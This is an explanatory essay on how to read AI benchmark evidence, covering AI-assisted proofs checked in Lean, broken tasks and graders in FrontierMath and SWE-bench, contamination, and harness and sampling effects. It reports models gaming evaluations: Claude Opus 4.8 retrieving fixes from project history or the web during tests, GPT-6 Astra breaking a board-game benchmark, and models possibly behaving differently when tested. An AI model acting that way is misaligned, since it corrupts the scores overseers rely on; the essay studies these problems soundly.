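New mathematics is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a series of such results over six months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI had written its results in full in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

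On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Human experts have examined the most important result, a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in detail. They include Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly uses. The proof connects existing concepts in unexpected ways but introduces no new ones, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

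#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It is a statement about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. In the version the checkers used, every s where the function equals zero has real part ½, except the negative even integers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

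Lean can confirm that code proves the theorem it states, but people still have to make sure that this is the right theorem. The following day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. They gave four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement more than a year before the proof.
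- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the logs of Sutherland's own checks at MIT. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. The checks also cover a more general hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Using an AI tool does not make the result circular, because the verdicts came from proof checkers that apply fixed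 logical rules, and other people can repeat the runs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two shorter versions, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported. The shorter one has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and Rubinstein has checked it too. The original's length was therefore a poor guide to how difficult the argument is.

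The proof's correctness is therefore about as well established as a computer check can make it, but mathematicians do not yet have a complete, readable account. Rubinstein's draft runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute has also not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

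#### What the proof adds to the case for understanding

The formal checks do not show how much of the work Claude did. The evidence for that is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for a technique in it that does not work for whole numbers. The substitute was a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. That admission makes it hard to believe he supplied those parts himself. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared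 the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

Even on this account, the proof is strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read. Claude could not have looked up the answer. An independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a long draft proof on the same day, but he worked without AI and took a completely different approach. The ingredients of a new proof may still come from the training text, as they did in OpenAI's October proof, but most work by human mathematicians also draws on earlier work.

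Unlike a benchmark score, a single proof shows only that a model, with an expert to direct it, can do something at least once. It gives no success rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems Claude tried and failed to solve. It also doesn't show how the model would do in other fields. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every attempt, so the model can discard its mistakes before anyone sees them.

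Models in the Potemkin experiments could explain a concept but often could not use it. The November proof reversed this pattern, because the result came first and people are still using models to help explain it. Testers therefore have to check both whether a model can explain a concept and whether it can use it.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In the behavioural sense, a model understands a concept if it uses the concept correctly in all relevant cases, including new and oddly worded ones. Mancoridis and colleagues use this sense when they define understanding as agreement with f\* everywhere. Scores are direct evidence about understanding in this sense, and the evidence is stronger when the tasks are more varied. Such understanding also comes in degrees, since a model may handle 99% of cases correctly and fail on the rest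 in ways that would surprise a teacher.

In the mechanistic sense, understanding depends on how the model produces its answers. Two models could get the same score even if one works through the problems and the other matches them to stored patterns. Altered questions provide indirect evidence, since a model that relied on stored answers should fail when the numbers change. Direct evidence has to come from inside the network, but Freiesleben points out that researchers have so far explained mainly narrow behaviours there.

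The philosophical sense of understanding concerns whether a model grasps what its words mean or merely produces them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room with a rulebook that lets him write perfect Chinese replies. Searle concluded that the man still understands no Chinese. Critics respond that the man and the rulebook together might understand it. The replies are the same whoever is right, so no test score can settle the dispute.

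Freiesleben argues that people can usefully speak of a model's capabilities without settling what the model really possesses, because such language helps them describe and predict what it will do. Before an engineering firm uses a model to check a bridge design, for example, it needs to know whether a model that can state the formula for the load on a beam will also apply it correctly to a beam of unusual shape, but it does not need a theory of meaning.

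## Checking the questions, the grading and prior exposure to the test

An engineering firm that treats a model's score as evidence assumes that the test marked right answers as right and that the model worked the answers out instead of remembering them. Audits in 2026 found that one or both assumptions were false for several well-known benchmarks. The questions and the grading need checking first, because a faulty grader can reward a model for having seen the answers.

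### Faulty questions and faulty graders

A benchmark task has at least three parts that can contain mistakes: the question, the reference answer, and the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct. Agent benchmarks add a fourth, the computer environment the model works in. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists tests that need network access among the typical problems.

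Faults can move a score in either direction. A wrong reference answer costs a correct model the mark, while a grader that checks too little gives the mark to a poor answer. Let e be the share of broken tasks, a the model's success rate on sound tasks and b its success rate on broken ones. The score S is then:

S = (1 − e) × a + e × b

If nobody can pass the broken tasks, b is zero and a perfect model scores only 1 − e. If 20% of tasks are broken in this way, a model that scores 72% has solved 90% of the solvable tasks. A reader who sees 28% of the benchmark unsolved will overestimate how much is left to do.

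The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had far more errors than its makers expected. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher several hours each. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader checks the result. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, after human reviewers had gone through the flags. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Errors were about as common among the 50 hardest problems (19) as among the other 300 (128).

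In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that about 30% of the problems were out of reach of the models of the time. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious, so it attributed 10 points of the 30 to errors and concluded that the other 20% of problems were probably too hard. Errors in 42% of problems could account for the whole 30%, although models may have already solved some of the faulty problems. Scores from before and after the correction also come from different tests, so a rise between them may partly reflect the corrections.

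### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from the history of real software projects. The model receives a project's code as it stood before a change, along with a description of the change, and has to write the new code. Hidden tests determine whether the code passes. The project's programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular version of the change, so passing may require details that aren't in the description.

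On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and they found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The faults were mainly of four kinds:

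- Overly strict tests reject correct solutions because they require a specific detail, such as a function name, that the task never specified.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.

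If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even if the model passed every sound task, at least 75 of its passes (587 minus 512) were on broken tasks. The minimum is 56 with the agents' count of broken tasks and 105 with the engineers' count. The model probably failed some of the sound tasks, in which case more of its passes were on broken ones.

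Low-coverage tests may explain some of these passes, since a model can pass them without any special knowledge, but there are too few to explain them all. Low coverage was the fault the engineers named most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of the 105 passes were on tasks with a different main fault. The model may have guessed the missing detail from the style of the surrounding code, remembered it from training or found the original solution during the test. Some reviewers may also have called a task broken when a good programmer could have worked out what was wanted.

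The arithmetic can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that the model is a worse programmer than its score suggests. If 30% of tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% is consistent with any success rate on sound tasks from about 72%, if the model passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 75 of the broken ones. The score is therefore a much less precise measure of how often the model writes correct code than its decimal place implies.

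There is some evidence that models find the original solutions. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor examined records of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieval therefore inflated the score, but the 14-point loss is much smaller than the roughly 55 points that came from retrieved fixes. If all the losses were on tasks where the model had looked up the fix, it could still pass about three-quarters of those tasks without doing so.

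The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers in February, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it.

Few readers can carry out audits like these. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Elliot Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI audits benchmarks and rates them as "verified", "flawed" or lacking enough information. Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". That rating is a reason not to rely on small differences in score, but correcting a score also requires knowing how many tasks are broken and whether they raise or lower it. According to the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to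 break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, so a grader that worked for older models may need another check when a more capable model takes the test.

Audits also find more mistakes as AI models improve. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect instructions, tests and solutions in depth, which was previously too expensive. Error estimates from a few years ago are therefore probably too low, and a benchmark with no known errors may never have been audited.

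### How a model can have seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without having the ability it is meant to test. Developers can contaminate a model accidentally, because the training data is so large that nobody reads more than a tiny part of it.

The simplest form of prior exposure is a copy of the questions in the training data. Web pages reproduce exam papers and benchmark files, often with the answers, and developers collect those pages when they gather training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Reuse increases the risk of exposure because the material may have been online for years.

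The answers to programming benchmarks may also be in ordinary public projects. If a benchmark uses a bug that programmers fixed in 2019, the correct code has been in the project ever since, and the release notes may describe the change. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, pointed out that public training datasets already contain such bug reports and code changes. Half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. They considered it safe to assume that all current and future models had probably trained on the projects, later changes to them, and even the bug reports themselves.

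Test material can also enter training data in different words. A forum post may explain the trick behind a competition problem without quoting the problem, or a website may translate it into another language. Developers increasingly use one model to write training material for the next, and the older model may reproduce a benchmark question with new names and numbers.

Training on similar tasks is harder to classify because there is no sharp line between contaminating a model and teaching it a skill. A developer who changes the numbers in a test question and trains on the result has contaminated the model, but one who trains on thousands of new bug fixes has taught it to fix bugs. For a narrow claim, such as that a model can fix small bugs in Python code, practice on similar bugs is harmless. Practice on similar tasks does weaken the evidence for claims that a model can adapt to unfamiliar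 work, such as claims based on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Looking up an answer during the test, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on SWE-bench Pro, is a separate problem from contamination and is easier to prevent. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes any project history from after the bug report, but no comparable step removes an answer the model has already learned.

### Detecting contamination

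Developers can search their training data for text that also appears in the test, for example by flagging any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test question. This catches direct copies with little effort, but it misses paraphrases and translations, and a stock phrase can cause a false alarm. The larger weakness is that outsiders can't check the result, because most companies keep their training data secret.

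Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file of the test. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and testers can check whether a finished model can complete it from its first few characters. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string, as easily happens when people paste them into forums. It also doesn't cover solutions that were public before the benchmark existed. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on a document containing it, but that document may not have included the questions.

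Testers without access to the training data can prompt a model for memorised answers. They might give it the first half of a question and ask for the rest, or ask for the official solution by its reference number. If the model exactly reproduces something long and arbitrary, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, because the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Failure to reproduce the text shows very little, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt, the developer may have trained the model not to recite text, or the model may have memorised just enough to choose the right approach.

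The most direct way to check for prior exposure is to write a second test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and compare the scores. This measures how much the original score overstates performance on new questions, however the model was exposed to the test material. Making the new questions equally hard is difficult. For instance, the drop in scores on the rebuilt ImageNet could also have come from slightly harder pictures.

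A model trained before the original test was published can help separate the two causes, since it cannot have trained on the questions. Suppose such a model scores 50% on the original and 45% on the twin, while a recent model scores 90% and 70%. The older model's result suggests that the twin is about 5 points harder, which leaves about 15 points of the recent model's 20-point drop unexplained. This correction is rough, because the extra difficulty may not lower both models' scores by the same amount. Twin tests are also expensive to write, and each one starts to leak into training data once its makers publish it.

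An easier test for contamination compares a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. A contaminated model should do better on the older tasks. Brand and Denain mention that a model did better on the newer tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal. That is the opposite of what contamination would produce, but they warn that the sample was too small and that the newer tasks may have been easier.

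### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming ability, and its history shows how faulty grading and contamination can reinforce each other. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took bug reports and other requests from 12 public software projects written in Python. Many tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experienced programmers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain still considered it one of the best public tests of AI programming agents, with errors in about 5% to 10% of tasks.

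Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Either the remaining tasks were too hard for the models, or they were flawed. To find out, OpenAI had at least six software engineers audit each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

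The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, solutions could pass the tests only by using a specific implementation. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of a certain kind of annotation. The hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution under any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One of these was based on a code change that had fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one of the problems, but the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

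The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that passed every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models, at 80.9%, may already have been close to the highest score they could earn fairly. That alone could explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate among them does not apply to the other 362. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as the fault rate for the whole benchmark, which would mean about 297 faulty tasks instead of 82.

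Even so, OpenAI's count is well above the earlier estimate. Brand and Denain had manually checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. The two audits drew their samples differently. Their reviewers may also have disagreed about how much a programmer should be able to infer from a vague request, a judgment that no audit can fully avoid.

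The faulty tests increased the advantage that a model could get from contamination. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a popular tool for building websites, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting had been added in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. A model that writes good code but was not trained on information about later versions of Django would probably fail this task.

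OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using versions that do not reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 questioned each model. For every task, it received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of getting the target model to reveal memorised information about the task. Another model rated how much each reply revealed. For the cases with the strongest ratings, a further check looked at whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer in its questions. OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published.

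All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of prior exposure than others. When given only a task's reference number, Gemini described the bug, which concerned line breaks at the end of usernames, and provided the corrected code and the exact line numbers. This is hard to explain unless Gemini had already seen the material.

GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description saying that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the fragment did not mention. A good programmer could have guessed most of that condition.

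Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from a file in Astropy, an astronomy library. The official fix deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, where any model taking the test can read them. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The published evidence shows that all three companies' models had seen at least the underlying code. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI gave examples rather than a count of affected tasks or a comparison with an equivalent test the models hadn't seen. *The Decoder* also raised a possible strategic motive,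 since retiring a contaminated benchmark removes one on which rival models may look better than they are. However, OpenAI published evidence against its own model, and readers can compare the examples with the official fixes.

SWE-bench Pro was the recommended replacement. OpenAI's questioner found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The later audit of its tasks shows that a benchmark can be better protected from memorisation and still have a large share of broken tests.

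### Private tests and the Artificial Analysis index

A private test set withholds the questions or the answers from the public. This blocks the most common routes to contamination, because nobody can copy a file that was never online. It does not stop a developer from training on similar tasks, and the protection depends on who has access. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a tester must also send the developer the questions and trust it not to keep them for training.

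Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone can read the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and point out a faulty test. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so most outside mathematicians could not check the rest for mistakes.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking that combines nine benchmarks into one score. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of that score, after a shift of most of the weight to private material. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. (Developers of an open-weight model publish its trained numbers so that anyone can run it.) Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46.

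The gap may have grown because open-weight models had trained on the public tests and lost their advantage once the questions were private. It may also have grown because Artificial Analysis added two benchmarks, removed three, revised three others and set new weights. Readers can work out where most of the 12 points come from using the weights and privacy labels in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

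| Benchmark | Weight | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 15% | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level academic questions) | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Yes | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |
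| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five benchmarks | 50% | 35 of the 50 points | – | – | about 1 point or less |

The two largest contributions come from tests that are not private, and together account for about 7 of the 12 points. If contamination had raised Kimi's scores, it should have helped most on tests like these, especially HLE-Diamond, which is a refined version of an older public exam. The table shows only the gap in version 5, not how each change contributed to its growth since version 4.3. Kimi may still have gained from contamination on the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis removed.

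The choice of questions can widen a gap between models even when none of them has seen the questions before. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40 because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Claude leads Kimi by 16 points on those 40. If both models would get the 30 easy ones right, Claude's lead on the full set would be about 9 points (16 multiplied by 40/70). Dropping the easy questions does make the test more useful for comparing the leading models.

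The gap depends even more on which models count as open. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights when Artificial Analysis published the index. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, 26 points behind Claude.

One revision comes closer to testing for contamination. For AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and how often models make facts up, Artificial Analysis removed the questions it had published and those that had become too easy. It also added new questions and fixed faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median difference was only 0.6. Public questions therefore don't seem to have raised most models' scores much, though the other changes may have hidden part of the effect.

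To isolate contamination, a tester would have to give the same models equally difficult public and private questions, with the same harness and grader. Artificial Analysis has now made this comparison possible by releasing a new public sample of AA-Omniscience, calibrated so that models perform about equally well on the public and private questions. If a later model does clearly better on the public sample, contamination will be the most likely reason.

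## Deciding whether a difference between two scores means anything

Suppose one model scores four points higher than another on a benchmark whose questions are sound and new to both. The testers may have run the models under different conditions, or the gap may be no larger than chance often produces. If both scores are close to the maximum, the benchmark may no longer be able to distinguish the models.

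### The conditions of the two runs

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. Each game takes many moves, so a model's score depends heavily on what it can remember. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six effort settings (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

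| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter added at least 35 points and lowered the cost at every setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, higher effort mostly reduced the total cost, probably because better-planned moves shortened the games. More effort did not always raise Astra's score, which was 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with none.

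Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, a detail TNW had omitted when it published the comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Its advance over Sol is still very large, but the difference in harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison.

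Effort settings can change a ranking as well as a score. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27 per task. Opus leads by about 3 points if each model runs at its maximum, but Sol leads by about 20 if a customer can spend only about a dollar per task. A claim that Opus 5.5 is better than Sol is therefore incomplete without a budget or an effort setting.

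A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems (13%) each time, but not all the same ones. Counting a problem as solved if either attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@2, gives eight problems (17%). A company that reports its own model's best of several attempts beside a rival's single attempt gives its model an advantage unrelated to ability.

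Some test conditions that affect scores rarely appear in a results table. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests, changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved the same model's score by up to 15 points. The choice of hosting company made an even larger difference. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, through some hosts and below 40% through others.

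The computer that runs an agent's task can also affect the result. If a testing system stops any program that briefly exceeds its memory limit, the agent may fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Anthropic ran the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, and ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports a 6-point gap in scores between the highest and lowest levels. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they could not solve before.

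These effects are largest for agents and poorly configured hosts. On simple question-and-answer tests, competent testers can get similar results. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores for their own models on GPQA Diamond with its own runs and found that most matched closely. A score is therefore not suspect merely because a company reported it for its own model. On an agent benchmark, though, a lead of a few points is meaningful only if both scores come from matching harnesses, effort settings and computing environments.

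### Scores that understate ability

A harness can hide an ability the model has. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its record of earlier moves.

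OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings and published the experiment to defend its own model, but the explanation is credible because ARC Prize's later results for Astra show the same pattern.

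ARC Prize has a reasonable case for its Standard harness. Every model gets the same simple interface, no company can tune it, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under such conditions. But identical treatment can disadvantage some models more than others. The harness discards a model's earlier reasoning, which hurts models trained to rely on that reasoning more than it hurts others. The Provider Adapter removes this handicap by using features that each company designed for its own model, but this makes it harder to attribute a difference in scores to the models alone. ARC Prize now reports both results.

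A better harness may also close the gap between models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. The same model scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if both runs used equally difficult games. If the claim holds up, much of Astra's lead over Opus 5 came from memory and tools.

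If the questions are new and the grading is sound, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks with the equipment it had, but a low score shows only that this combination of model, instructions and equipment failed. A better combination may succeed the next day. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real user.

### Sampling error

Two runs of the same model on the same benchmark can get different scores by chance, because the model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Statisticians also treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the similar questions that its makers could have written, so a model might score well partly because the sample happened to include questions it could answer.

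Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. If each answer is either right or wrong, a model with score s on n independent questions has a standard error of

SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate on questions of that kind. When two models score s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

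SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

As a rough rule, a difference smaller than 1.96 times this figure could easily be chance.

Two four-point leads in the Artificial Analysis results show how much the number of questions matters. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 63% to 59%. On HLE-Diamond, Opus leads Astra by 68% to 64%. According to Artificial Analysis, the first test has 70 tasks and the second has 1,000 questions. With one attempt per question, the formula requires a lead of about 16 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 4.1 points on HLE-Diamond, so Astra's lead is far too small and Opus's is just short of the threshold.

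This calculation is too strict, because it treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a tester can compare them question by question and remove much of the luck involved in which questions the test contains. In this paired comparison, the standard error is

SE of the paired difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If r is 0.5 and the models have similar standard errors, the result is about the same as the standard error of one model alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in over 100,000 pairs and found that this shortcut works on many benchmarks. It lowers the required lead on HLE-Diamond to about 2.9 points, so Opus's lead there is probably more than chance. On Terminal-Bench-Science the requirement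 is still about 11 points.

Artificial Analysis gives models three attempts at each Terminal-Bench-Science task, which further reduces the lead a model needs. Averaging over attempts reduces the variation in a model's answers to the same question, which Wang calls prediction noise. It doesn't reduce data noise, the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once models are paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by 11 points without pairing or averaging. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. With only 70 tasks and three attempts at each, a four-point lead would probably remain in doubt.

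Data noise matters only for claims that go beyond the questions in the test, as most claims about mathematical or programming ability do. It doesn't matter for a claim that a model solved a particular list of open problems, because that claim is only about the problems on the list.

The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. It assumes independent questions, but some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate the same problem into many languages. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions that come from only 250 problems. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and roughly tripled on DROP, a reading test. The same concern applies to AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index and draws its 91 tasks from four scenarios. If a model's success depends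 largely on the scenario, these tasks provide much less information than 91 unrelated ones would.

When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader and its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors for ratings of safety and political ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding more questions doesn't fix this, because the grader's bias affects all the answers. The effect is probably smaller where the grader only checks a short answer against a reference, as on HLE-Diamond.

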